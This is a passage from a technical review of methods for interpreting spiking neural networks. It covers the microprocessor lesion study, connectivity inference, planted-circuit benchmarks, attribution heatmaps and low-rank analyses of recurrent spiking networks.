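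The next analysis measured correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent badly mispredicted how often larger groups switched together. A simple adder shows how this can happen. Its sum digit is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If each input is on half the time at random, the sum digit is uncorrelated with either input, but the two inputs together determine it completely.

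The researchers also averaged the activity of nearby transistors, much as an electrode picks up many neurons at once. Different areas of the chip had different rhythms, and the mix of frequencies resembled that in brain recordings. Neuroscientists sometimes treat such rhythms as clues to how brain regions communicate, but in the chip they were by-products of the computation.

Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. It correctly detected that the instruction decoder affects the chip's status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But it also falsely detected communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

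Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to summarise the activity of all 3,510 transistors as six underlying signals. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some of the six matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These are real parts of the design, but they don't explain what the processor does with the data. Someone without the list of known signals would also have found the six harder to identify.

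### A state machine that outsiders could not read

The processor has several properties that some people expect to make spiking networks transparent. Its transistors are on or off, and engineers designed it as a state machine, whereas most digital networks are state machines only in a formal sense. Jonas and Kording could also observe and change anything in it, but their methods did not reveal how it works. Discrete signals and a state-machine design are therefore not enough for an outsider to understand a system.

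The difficulty was in finding the explanation, not in its length. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that large trained networks have compact descriptions, but the 6502 has one, and students learn it. Jonas and Kording note that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. An analyst who examines a trained spiking network usually doesn't know what parts to look for.

### Is a chip a fair test?

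Neuroscientists disagreed about the study. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Jonas recalls that some people at a workshop loved it and others accused the researchers of attacking a straw man. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". In the brain, he said, "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run any program. Brains also have backup circuits and change their connections as they learn.

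That last difference matters a lot for the lesion experiment. No study of the processor's transistors alone could have found the instructions for Donkey Kong, because they are in the game's memory. A trained network stores what it has learned in its weights, so silencing a unit has at least some chance of removing something specific to one task.

*Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, develops this objection. Engineers deliberately make a computer's layers independent so that game programmers don't have to think about transistors. Training instead adjusts all of a network's parts together to improve its overall performance, which may tie individual units more closely to things in the outside world. The essay points out that researchers have used tools much like those of neuroscience to find many interpretable units in language models and to change the models'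 behaviour predictably.

This explanation is a guess, but it is plausible, and it gives some reason to expect the analysis methods to work better on trained spiking networks than on the 6502. However, the advantage would come from training rather than from spikes, so dense networks would share it.

Jonas and Kording replied that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor, far fewer modules and no randomness. They saw little reason to think the same methods would be more meaningful on brains. This is a good answer to the complaint that brains are more complicated, but a weaker one to the complaint that a chip's hardware is separate from its software.

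The use of whole games is another weakness. Starting a game uses many of the processor's functions at once, so it is hard to tell from a crash which function failed. Jonas and Kording agree that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They used whole games partly because neuroscientists face the same problem. Hardly any behaviour involves only one kind of computation in the brain. Engineers can avoid the problem more easily in an artificial network because they can feed it any input they like.

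Other experiments might have worked better. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests starting with one transistor, changing its voltages and watching its output. An analyst could then test small groups of transistors to identify logic gates, and later test adders and other modules. Combined with the wiring diagram, the results might produce a description that satisfies an engineer. The plan depends on the chip having modules that an analyst can isolate and test. Benster points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a comparable hierarchy, and nobody knows whether most trained networks have one either.

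The neural processing expert Michael Lewicki told Communications of the ACM that one group's failure doesn't mean a whole field that has spent decades developing specialised tools and theories will also fail. But he agreed that more data would not solve the problem without better theory. Astronomers had plenty of data on the planets before Newton explained why they move as they do.

### Knowing the answer in advance

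A test with a known answer can also make a method look better than it is. Lindsay warns that researchers who know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing. Jonas and Kording, for example, chose to extract six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results. Lindsay adds that simple, hand-designed test cases favour methods that find the kinds of mechanism people already expect.

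Lindsay therefore prefers to test the methods of neuroscience on trained artificial networks, whose algorithms nobody knows beforehand, and to check the resulting explanations with new experiments. Lindsay and David Bau made a similar case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023). Several studies of artificial networks that Lindsay reviews have already cast doubt on the popular method of measuring a unit's selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to some inputs than to others. They found that selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's importance, and that strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

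We can also judge an explanation by what it lets someone do. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (Gurushankar and Grover, 2021) builds on Lazebnik's idea that people who understand a system can fix it. Under its definition, an analyst must produce a short computer program that takes a desired behaviour and returns the smallest set of changes that would make the system behave that way. Each change alters what one unit computes at one time step. The program must be short so that the analyst cannot just store a simulation of the whole system and try every possible change.

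This definition requires both a compact description and the ability to predict the effects of interventions, two of the standards used earlier. Gurushankar and Grover proved that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm can meet it for every system, but they also gave small examples that an analyst can reverse-engineer in this sense.

### Lesions in a network that plays Space Invaders

In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) repeated the lesion test on an artificial network. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a small network that plays Space Invaders. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for people, so it had learned the game to some degree.

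They first removed its units and connections one at a time. Removing a unit called neuron 0, along with its connection to itself, had little effect. But removing only that connection did more damage than any other single removal. This is probably because neuron 0 stays active without the connection and sends harmful signals, whereas a removed neuron sends none.

The researchers then removed many combinations of units and calculated each unit's Shapley value. This measure from game theory is the average difference a unit makes to the score across many combinations of the other units. Suppose a network scores 10 if either unit A or unit B works and 0 if neither does. Removing either unit alone leaves the score at 10, so neither appears to matter. To calculate the Shapley values, we add the units in every possible order. The unit added first raises the score by 10 and the other adds nothing,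 so each gets an average of 5.

Neuron 0 was the most important unit in the network by this measure. In a few pairs of units, removing one disrupted the network's play, but removing both restored it. Single lesions can therefore mislead in neural networks as well as in computer chips. Testing combinations of units helps, but there were too many to test them all, so the researchers used a sample. A Shapley value also measures only how much a unit contributes, not what it does, so they had to study the network's mechanism separately.

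### Inferring connections from spikes

Biologists often cannot see the wiring of a circuit, so they try to infer it from recorded activity. Das and Fiete tested this kind of inference in 2020 on simulated networks whose wiring they knew. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes a ring of spiking neurons, each with the same pattern of connections to the others. Das and Fiete kept the pattern fixed and varied the strength of the connections.

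Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020) reports that when connections were strong, a wide range of inference methods found connections between unconnected neurons whose activity was highly correlated. It explains that this error remains even with recordings from every neuron and any amount of data.

The cause is a mismatch between how the network works and what the statistical model assumes. Suppose neuron C drives both A and B, which have no connection to each other. A and B will fire together, and a good method should attribute this to C. But suppose C's effect on both neurons levels off at high activity, while the model assumes the effect is linear. The model then cannot explain all of B's activity from C alone. A's activity levels off in the same way as B's, so A helps to predict the rest, and the model adds a false connection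 from A to B that more data only makes appear more certain.

Das and Fiete found that if researchers briefly suppress the network's activity and record it soon afterwards, a simple analysis of correlations can recover the wiring much better than a sophisticated analysis of ordinary activity.

Engineers don't have to infer the connections of an artificial spiking network, but anyone who concludes from a list of spikes that one group of units drives another risks the same error, even if the list includes every spike.

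Comparing a model's activity with a brain's also has limits. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) showed in *System Identification of Neural Systems* that scores of how similarly two networks respond are of limited use in identifying their higher-level architecture.

### Networks with planted circuits

In their version of the microprocessor test, interpretability researchers build a network around a known circuit and check whether a method finds it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes Tracr, a tool that translates a human-readable program into a transformer. Researchers can then compare the known program with what a circuit-finding method returns.

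The review warns that methods that work on Tracr's networks may fail on ordinarily trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this with transformers that contain a known circuit but have weights and activity similar to ordinary trained transformers. This makes the test more realistic, but people still chose the circuits, so Lindsay's concern about expected mechanisms applies here too.

When there is no planted circuit to compare against, researchers usually test a proposed circuit for faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full network's performance when they ablate everything else. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these scores can change a lot with seemingly minor details of the ablation, so a score partly reflects the researcher's choices. A more recent paper, *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted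 and How It Is Compared* (2026), raises a similar concern in its title.

The result of ablating a unit can also depend on the ablation method in spiking networks, where silencing the unit seems the obvious choice. Suppose unit B fires when its input exceeds 1 and keeps no potential between steps. Unit A contributes 0.6 at every step, while unit C contributes 0.6 only when a certain sound is present, so B fires only when the sound is present. If we silence A, B never fires, so A looks essential for detecting the sound. If we replace A's output with its average, nothing changes, so A looks irrelevant. Both results are correct, because B needs A's constant input but that input carries no information about the sound.

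Planted circuits could also help test whether spikes make networks easier to interpret. Researchers could plant a known circuit in a ReLU network, then use Stanojevic and colleagues' exact conversion to produce a spiking network with the same circuit. They could give each network to a different group of analysts who do not know the circuit and see which group finds it sooner. Because the networks would differ only in their signals, any consistent advantage would have to come from how well people and their tools handle spikes.

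## Heatmaps and feature analysis of trained spiking classifiers

Most research on explaining trained spiking networks focuses on which parts of an input led to a particular answer, rather than on the harder problem of finding circuits. An attribution method scores how much each input, unit or spike contributed to an output. For image classifiers, researchers usually show the scores as a heatmap over the image.

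### Why tools for dense networks need changing

Many attribution methods for dense networks rely on gradients. Grad-CAM, one of the best known, calculates how much the score for a class such as "lion" would change if activity in each part of a layer rose slightly. It then highlights the places where the influential units are active.

Spikes are all-or-none, so they don't provide useful gradients for computing heatmaps. The same problem makes spiking networks hard to train. Analysts can use the surrogate gradients from training, but these are approximations.

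Spiking networks are also harder to analyze because their activity is spread over time. Image classifiers often use filters, small pattern detectors applied at every position in the image. For each image, a filter in a dense network produces one map of continuous values. In a spiking network that runs for 25 time steps, the same filter produces 25 maps of zeros and ones, and the analyst has to decide how to combine them.

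### Scoring a unit by its recent spikes

Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*, first tried Grad-CAM with surrogate gradients. The heatmaps for early layers were blurred, probably because approximation errors build up as the gradient passes back through the network. Their alternative, Spike Activation Map, needs no gradients. It assumes that spikes in quick succession matter most, since they are more likely to push the next unit over its threshold before its potential leaks away.

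At time *t*, each earlier spike at time *t′* scores exp(−γ(*t* − *t′*)), where γ sets how quickly a spike's importance fades. A unit's score is the sum over its earlier spikes. Take γ = 0.5 and two units that have each fired three times before step 10:

| Unit | Earlier spikes at steps | Scores of those spikes | Total at step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 9 | 0.22 + 0.37 + 0.61 | 1.20 |
| B | 1, 4, 7 | 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.22 | 0.28 |

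If both units fire at step 10, A adds about four times as much to the heatmap as B does. A unit that is silent at step 10 adds nothing, whatever its history. With γ = 0, the method would only count spikes and would treat A and B alike. Kim and Panda got their worst results with that setting.

The formula uses neither a class label nor the weights that lead to the output. A bright region therefore shows that units there are firing rapidly, but not that their firing favoured the answer "lion".

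Kim and Panda judged their heatmaps by how closely they resembled Grad-CAM heatmaps from a dense network, which assumes that both networks rely on the same parts of the image. Heatmaps from spiking networks converted from dense ones matched less closely than those from networks trained with spikes, although conversion is meant to preserve what the dense network computes. The heatmaps may partly reflect how a network spreads its spikes over time, as well as which parts of the image it uses.

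### Testing a heatmap by changing the input

Deletion and insertion tests don't need a reference heatmap. In a deletion test, researchers remove pixels in the order the heatmap ranks them, highest first, and record the network's accuracy as they go. If the ranking is good, accuracy falls quickly. The deletion score is the area under the accuracy curve, so lower is better. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. Accuracy should then rise quickly, so a higher score is better.

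Suppose accuracy falls from 100% to 40%, 20%, 10% and 10% as we delete successive quarters of the pixels. The area under the curve is 0.31. With a worse ranking, accuracy might fall to 90%, 70%, 40% and 10%, giving an area of 0.64.

Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, tested Spike Activation Map by deleting and inserting individual input spikes. On small photographs encoded with one spike per pixel, its ranking of the spikes did worse than a random ranking, and the reversed ranking did better than random. On recordings of hand gestures from an event camera, which sends spikes only when something moves, the original ranking beat the reversed one. The researchers could only speculate about why. Rapid firing thus seems to mark important evidence in one network and unimportant evidence in another, and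 an analyst cannot tell which case applies from a list of spikes.

### Using gradients anyway

Bitar and colleagues' own methods use surrogate gradients. They use each output unit's spike count as the score for its class, then estimate how that score would change if a spike appeared or disappeared at each pixel and time step. For photographs, they sum the results over time to get an ordinary heatmap. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) applies a similar gradient to a spiking network that detects financial fraud.

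A gradient at one point can mislead, so Bitar and colleagues also adapted integrated gradients, which combines the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. For a photograph, the path is a series of images that brighten gradually from black. Spikes in an event-camera recording are either present or absent and can't be scaled gradually, so the researchers built a path by including more and more of the recording's time steps.

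On the gesture recordings, this method identified the important spikes well enough that deleting fewer than 5% of the possible spike positions destroyed the network's response to its predicted class. On photographs, the gradient methods, which use the network's internals, did not outperform LIME and RISE, two older methods that only alter parts of an image and measure how the output changes. Integrated gradients was faster than LIME, however, taking 1.5 seconds per image compared with about 50.

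The heatmaps also differed vastly across the four input codes that Bitar and colleagues compared. Time-to-first-spike coding produced heatmaps with clear clusters, while two codes that use many spikes per pixel produced noisy heatmaps that did not seem to focus on the object.

Surrogate gradients also remove a useful guarantee. In a dense network, the pixel scores from integrated gradients add up to the change in the output. If the output for "lion" is 2 for a black image and 12 for the photograph, the pixel scores sum to 10. Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot (2026) tested this in small spiking transformers for images in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems*. The sum differed from the true change by a median of 24%. It differed by 27% in a version without spiking units, whose only all-or-none step was attention, where image patches exchange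 information. The thresholds therefore seem to cause the error, whether or not the units spike over time.

Sotero and colleagues propose thermal integration, a method that needs no gradients. It first makes the units belonging to each image patch fire at random, at their usual rate, so that they carry no other information about the image. It then gradually reduces the randomness one patch at a time and credits each change in the output to that patch. The scores add up exactly to the total change in output, but the full method runs the network 13,328 times per image, and the results are still noisy. Heatmaps from two halves of the random samples had a correlation of only 0.63.

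Thermal integration came second of ten methods by average rank in the spiking transformer, but eighth in the version without spiking units. It can randomise only all-or-none units, so it cannot randomise the continuous units in the non-spiking version. The method therefore worked better on the spiking network, but an analyst of a dense network can use gradients instead.

### When silence is evidence

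*Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) introduced Temporal Spike Attribution, which uses the weights and the output, both of which Spike Activation Map ignores. At each time step, the method multiplies each unit's recent-spike score by the weights of its outgoing connections, carries the results forward layer by layer, and multiplies them by the probability of each class, calculated from the output units' potentials. Because weights can be negative, the method can show evidence against a class as well as for it.

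One version also counts silence. In a layer of ten units, each step without a spike counts one tenth as much as a spike, with the opposite sign. Nguyen and colleagues tested both versions on an artificial task with two on-off sensors and on recordings from sensors in people's homes, such as one that detects when someone is in bed. They flipped the most important stretches of input first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, so lower is better:

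| Task and network | Spikes and silences | Spikes only | Spike Activation Map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, shallowest | 0.115 | 0.404 | 0.628 |
| Artificial, deepest | 0.520 | 0.813 | 0.822 |
| Home sensors, shallowest | 0.006 | 0.086 | 0.329 |
| Home sensors, deepest | 0.154 | 0.505 | 0.377 |

Counting silences helped in every case. Adding the weights without the silences helped in the shallowest networks but did not consistently help in deeper ones. All three methods did worse on the deepest networks than on the shallowest. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that positive and negative scores cancel out, or shrink towards zero, as the method multiplies them across layers.

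The artificial task favours counting silences because one of its four classes means that both sensors are off. The home-sensor task was not designed that way, but the networks' accuracy on it, averaged over the classes, was only about 50%. That is well above the 9% from always giving the most common answer, but it means that many of the explanations are for a network that is often wrong.

The result still weakens part of the argument for transparency. When few units are active, the list of spikes is short, but an analyst who reads only that list can miss much of what determined the answer, because the many silent units also contribute to it.

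### Finding the filters behind a class

A heatmap explains a single classification. De Laet and colleagues designed SVEBI to find out what a spiking image classifier has learned about each class and to build heatmaps from the results. They count only three notable earlier works on interpreting or explaining these networks.

They tested SVEBI on a small network that recognises handwritten digits and on a spiking version of VGG19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers. The larger network receives each input photograph for 25 time steps and sorts photographs of animals into 50 classes with 89.8% accuracy.

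SVEBI first averages each filter's maps over time, so a position where the filter fires in 5 of 25 steps gets a value of 0.2. It then looks for a small set of filters whose responses predict the network's answers, by choosing weights *W* that minimise

‖XᵀW − Lᵀ‖²

Here X holds every filter's response to every training image, and L holds the class that the network chose for each image. For each class, the absolute values of the weights must sum to at most μ. This limit pushes most weights to zero, and the filters with non-zero weights count as relevant to the class.

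A filter's response could predict the answer without helping to produce it, so De Laet and colleagues ablated the relevant filters by setting their output to zero. For every limit from 1 to 50, accuracy on the class fell substantially more than when they ablated the same number of random filters.

Random filters are an easy baseline to beat, however. In the animal network, 318 of the 392 relevant filters are in the last convolutional layer, where filters tend to be specific to particular classes. Comparing them with random filters from the same layer would show whether SVEBI can identify the relevant filters within a layer or mainly selects the right layer.

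To see what a relevant filter responds to, the researchers took the 100 images that activated it most strongly, cropped each to the area the filter responded to, and averaged them. Some averages showed the fur patterns of tigers, zebras and leopards, and one showed a horned head for the ox. Others showed an animal's usual surroundings, such as the polar bear's. These averages help identify what parts of the network respond to. But averaging only the strongest responses can hide a filter's weaker responses to unrelated things, so it does not rule out polysemantic filters.

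### Were these features learned with spikes?

De Laet and colleagues copied the larger network's initial weights from a non-spiking VGG19 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then trained every layer further with spikes. The filters for fur or horns may therefore have come largely from that dense network.

SVEBI adapts VEBI, an earlier method for dense networks. De Laet and colleagues showed that this kind of analysis can work on a spiking network, but they did not run VEBI on a dense VGG19 trained on the same animal images, so we can't tell whether the spiking network's filters are easier to name than the dense network's.

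Averaging over time also discards spike timing, which is what most distinguishes a spiking network from a dense one. A position that fires at steps 1 to 5 and another that fires at steps 21 to 25 both get an average of 0.2. But this network chooses the class whose output unit has the highest potential after the last step. If the output units keep 90% of their potential at each step, an input at step 1 has only 8% as much effect on the final potential as an input at step 25. De Laet and colleagues acknowledge that treating all time steps as equally important could lose information, and they suggest weighting the steps in future work.

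*Fast gradient free activation maximization for neurons in spiking neural networks* describes an automated search for the stimuli that most excite a neuron. The search repeatedly changes a stimulus and checks the neuron's response. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) criticizes Spike Activation Map for considering only individual neurons and proposes studying groups of neurons that work together.

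*Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues, 2024) trains each layer of a spiking network separately to be very active when an image comes with the correct label and almost silent when the label is wrong. This produces highly selective units, which the paper uses to highlight features that make an image unlike a chosen class, such as a missing region. Dense networks trained with the same algorithm also develop sparse, specialised activity, so the selectivity seems to come from the training method rather than the spikes.

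### What the heatmap scores reward

To make a heatmap, SVEBI adds up the averaged maps of a layer's relevant filters and stretches the result to the size of the image. De Laet and colleagues compared these heatmaps with those from Bitar and colleagues' two gradient methods:

| Method | Digits: insertion (higher is better) | Digits: deletion (lower is better) | Animals: insertion | Animals: deletion |
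|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple gradients | 0.820 | 0.329 | 0.275 | 0.209 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.781 | 0.168 | 0.359 | 0.128 |
| SVEBI | 0.846 | 0.352 | 0.758 | 0.197 |

SVEBI scored best on both insertion tests, by a very large margin on the animals, but integrated gradients scored best on both deletion tests. This reversal would be surprising if the scores measured only how well a method finds important pixels.

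De Laet and colleagues suggest that the methods perform differently on insertion and deletion tests because of the shape of their heatmaps. SVEBI highlights smooth regions, so inserting them quickly restores a recognisable part of the animal. Gradient methods highlight scattered pixels, which form no recognisable shape when inserted but damage many parts of the image when deleted.

Scores also depend on how a test removes pixels. Sotero and colleagues compared versions of one attribution method that differed only in whether they replaced patches with black, blurred or grey ones. Each version scored highest on tests that removed patches the same way it did, and much worse on the others. For example, in an insertion test that started from a black image, the black version scored 0.768 and the blurred version 0.591. When the test started from a blurred image, the blurred version scored 0.883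 and the black version 0.736.

This may have affected the comparison with SVEBI. Integrated gradients starts from a black image, and it scored best on the deletion tests, which replaced pixels with black. It did badly on the insertion test on animals, which started from a blurred copy of the photograph. But it also came last on the insertion test on digits, which started from black, so the starting image can't fully explain the results. The scores are good evidence that SVEBI's heatmaps contain useful information, but weak evidence that they are more faithful to the network than the alternatives.

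### Explaining a non-spiking substitute

Another approach is to replace the spiking network with a continuous one and explain the replacement. In the Auckland University of Technology thesis *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods for Spiking Neural Networks*, Jung (2026) copied the weights of trained spiking networks into dense networks with continuous units, then applied SHAP to the dense networks. SHAP estimates the Shapley value of each input feature, a measure of its average contribution. Fakhar and Hilgetag used the same measure for units.

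Jung considers spiking networks harder to understand than dense ones, writing in a thesis that the usual opacity of neural networks is "intensified" in them because each prediction comes from many asynchronous interactions that a person could hardly trace. Jung also reviewed studies from 2019 to 2024 and found only 14 that strictly concerned explaining spiking networks. Many others used "explainable" to mean accurate or robust, or just described how a network was built.

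In one experiment, the task was to recognise attacks in internet traffic. The substitutes were 73% to 87% accurate, depending on how Jung encoded the labels, while a dense network trained directly on the task reached 100%. With one encoding, the substitute's four most important features were all among the dense network's top five, and both networks ranked the same feature first.

This agreement is encouraging, but it mainly shows that both networks picked up similar patterns in the data. A substitute explains the spiking network only if it gives the same answers for the same reasons, including when the spiking network is wrong. SHAP does not guarantee this and may even credit completely irrelevant features. *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) uses logic solvers to rule out such features.

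In a second experiment, spiking networks predicted people's depression levels from their moods, habits and test results. The substitutes had errors similar to the spiking networks', but their explanations were sometimes of little use. The substitute for one participant had the lowest error of all, yet its most important features were mostly one-time laboratory measurements, which can't explain daily changes in mood. That participant had reported the lowest level of depression more than ten times as often as all other levels combined, so the network had probably just learned to give the most common answer.

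Some spiking networks, such as those of Stanojevic and colleagues, have an exact dense equivalent. The dense network would be a perfect substitute for the spiking one, but the resulting explanation would be no simpler than one for the dense network.

### Where the evidence was and how the network used it

Even a completely accurate heatmap shows only where the evidence was. This can help an analyst choose which parts of a photograph to investigate, but it doesn't show what the network does with them. For a photograph of a leopard, SVEBI's heatmap for layer 12 highlights patches of fur, and its heatmap for layer 16 highlights the whole head. For a dolphin, the first two layers respond strongly to the surrounding water and the last layer to the animal.

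Suppose one network recognises leopards by the spots on their heads, however they are arranged, and another needs two eyes above a nose. Both could produce the same heatmap, with the whole head highlighted. To tell the networks apart, an analyst could cut the image of the head into pieces and shuffle them. Only the first network should still recognise the leopard.

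## Reverse-engineering trained recurrent spiking networks

To explain how a network uses evidence that arrives over time, an analyst has to follow its activity from one moment to the next. This is especially hard in recurrent networks, because their units send signals back to one another and one spike can influence later spikes throughout the network. If 800 units each fire 12 times per second, the network produces almost 10,000 spikes every second.

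Researchers who have explained trained recurrent spiking networks have mostly looked for patterns of activity that many units share, rather than following individual spikes. They then describe how the strength of each pattern changes.

### Two patterns in place of a table of weights

A few patterns are enough if the connections have the right structure. A weight matrix is low-rank if it is the sum of a few outer products, each built from two lists with one number per unit. The list **n** sets how much each unit counts towards a single reading of the network's activity. The list **m** sets how strongly that reading drives each unit in return. With two such pairs, the weight from unit *j* to unit *i* in a network of *N* units is

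W_ij = (m_i n_j + m′_i n′_j) / N

Suppose a network has four units, with **m** = **n** = (1, 1, −1, −1) and **m′** = **n′** = (1, −1, 1, −1). If the units' activity is (4, 2, 0, −2), the first reading is (4 + 2 − 0 + 2) / 4 = 2 and the second is (4 − 2 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1. The connections therefore send back 2**m** + 1**m′** = (3, 1, −1, −3). The original activity also had an extra 1 in every unit, which disappears because it matches neither pattern. From then on, two numbers, (2, 1), describe all four units, and an analyst can plot them as a point on a plane.

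The pairing of the lists determines how the point moves. Suppose the first reading drives the second pattern, and the second reading drives the first pattern with its sign reversed. The point then moves from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), (−2, −1), (1, −2) and back to (2, 1), so the network produces a rhythm.

The reduction is much greater in large networks. A thousand units have a million possible connections, but two pairs of lists contain only 4,000 numbers, and the analyst still has only two readings to follow. *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks* (2017) developed this theory for continuous units. The theory has limits even for those units, because activity can spread over many dimensions if the inputs do, however simple the connections are (Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens, *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, 2025).

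### Fixed points and attractors

A fixed point is a state that the network's rule leaves unchanged, such as (2, 1) in the first version of the example. An attractor is a state or set of states that activity returns to after a small disturbance. A network with two attractors can remember a choice between two options. An attractor can also be a cycle of states, which produces a rhythm, or a ring of states, like the one in the fly's compass.

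To find fixed points in a trained network, analysts search for states *h* that minimise

q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

where F(h) is the state that follows *h*. At a fixed point, *q* is zero. They then check whether small disturbances around that point grow or die away. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), continuous-valued networks trained on the same task can have very different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points. One explanation can therefore cover many networks.

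To find fixed points in a spiking network, an analyst must first smooth the spikes into something like a firing rate, because the potential of a unit that keeps firing never settles. The method therefore ignores individual spikes.

### Reliable factors from unreliable units

In *The centrality of population-level factors to network computation*, DePasquale, Sussillo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such patterns can explain a spiking network. They trained leaky integrate-and-fire units to produce chosen "factors", which are weighted sums of the network's smoothed spikes. Each unit received these factors as feedback, along with input from random connections unrelated to the task.

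| Task | Units | Factors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce a monkey's muscle activity as it turns a pedal | 800 | 12, from recordings of its motor cortex | 2% median error |
| Produce muscle activity for reaches in eight directions | 1,200 | 37, from a continuous-valued network | 8% median error |
| Add up one of two inputs, chosen by a cue, and report the sign | 800 | 9, from a continuous-valued network | Nearly 100% correct on easy trials |

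Single units revealed little about how the pedalling network worked. The simulation was deterministic, but starting each trial from different membrane potentials produced very different spikes. One unit stayed silent for about a second in one trial, although the factors driving it were much the same as in other trials. A unit's input from the factors had a correlation of 0.95 between trials, compared with 0.024 for the rest of its input. Because this other input also differed from unit to unit, its effects largely cancelled out when the network summed over hundreds of units.

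The researchers confirmed that the shared patterns mattered by removing parts of the input. The network could no longer produce the muscle activity when they removed any one of the largest patterns. Removing hundreds of small patterns, which together made up more than 15% of the variation in the input, had almost no effect.

In the third task, most units responded to a mixture of the cue and the choice. Two factors separated these signals, with one depending strongly on the cue and the other tracking the running total that determines the choice. DePasquale and colleagues also trained one network to do both pedalling and reaching. It used different factors for each task, but most of its units took part in both. Labelling the units individually would therefore have shown that most were polysemantic, even though the factors had clear roles.

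This evidence is limited because the researchers chose the factors in advance and trained the networks to have them. They showed that spiking networks can compute this way, but not that ordinary training leads to the same solution. They tried a surrogate-gradient method but could not get it to work on these tasks, though they suspect it would find similar solutions if it did.

### How far theory for continuous units applies to spikes

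Cimeša, Ciric and Ostojic (2023), in *Geometry of population activity in spiking networks with low-rank structure*, started from the theory instead. They simulated 12,500 spiking units, each with 1,250 random incoming connections, and added a weak low-rank part to the weights. They then predicted the spiking network's behaviour from a network of continuous units with the same kind of low-rank part.

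The predictions held for several kinds of behaviour. With one pair of lists, the spiking network had two stable states with different patterns of activity but the same average firing rate. With two pairs arranged as in the rotating example above, the units took turns firing in a cycle, so the total number of spikes barely changed. An analyst who tracked only that total would have missed both behaviours. A third arrangement produced a ring of states. In theory, activity in an infinitely large network can rest anywhere on the ring, but in both kinds of simulated network it drifted slowly to a few fixed points.

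The agreement depended on how much the researchers smoothed the spikes. After smoothing over 100 milliseconds, activity lay mostly in the predicted plane. Below about 10 milliseconds, fluctuations in the firing of the whole network dominated, and the theory for continuous units does not predict these. The theory also worked when units fired regularly or were partly synchronised, which surprised Cimeša and colleagues, who had expected it to work only when units fire irregularly and out of step.

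Cimeša and colleagues did not test networks in which each unit fires only a few spikes in response to an input. This gap matters because the timing of a single spike can carry much of the information in such networks. They also set the connections by formula, so their results do not show how often training produces a low-rank structure.

### Thresholds as boundaries

In the work described so far, the factors have a meaning but single units mostly do not. Podlaski and Machens (2023), in *Approximating nonlinear functions with latent boundaries in low-rank excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks*, found a way to give each unit a meaning too. In a network with one pair of lists, the potential of unit *i* is

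V_i = F_i x + E_i y

where *x* is the input and *y* is the network's output, a weighted sum of its smoothed spikes. The unit fires when V_i reaches its threshold T_i. On a graph of *y* against *x*, the points where this happens form a straight line, so every unit corresponds to a line.

For example, suppose two inhibitory units both have E = 1 and T = 0, while F is 2 for the first and −2 for the second. Each spike lowers *y* by 0.2, and between spikes *y* leaks back towards zero. If *x* is 1, the first unit fires whenever *y* rises to −2, which pushes it down to −2.2. The second unit would fire only if *y* reached 2, so it stays silent. If *x* is −1, the second unit fires and the first stays silent. The output therefore stays close to −2|x|. The first unit keeps *y* from rising above −2x, the second keeps it from rising above 2x, and each is silent while *y* is below its limit.

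Inhibitory units together form a boundary that holds the output in place. Excitatory units form an unstable boundary, because each spike pushes the output further past it. In a network with both, the output can settle where the boundaries cross, and that crossing point can follow almost any smooth function of the input. Podlaski and Machens used three units of each type to produce a zigzag function.

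This explains single units much more clearly than the other studies do, but the researchers tuned the thresholds themselves. With random values, many units usually lie beyond the boundary and never fire. The networks had only 5 to 50 units, and the researchers expect larger ones to need more patterns. *Storing overlapping associative memories on latent manifolds in low-rank spiking networks* (2024) extends the approach to memory. It separates the connections into a part that shapes the surface on which activity lies and a part that moves activity along that surface.

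The account also does not depend entirely on spikes. Podlaski and Machens showed that noise and slower synapses blur the boundary. As long as the boundary stays steep, the network's output, averaged over trials, then follows the same equation as the output of a network of continuous units. Each continuous unit has the same line as its spiking counterpart, but with a softer edge.

### Looking for a mechanism after training

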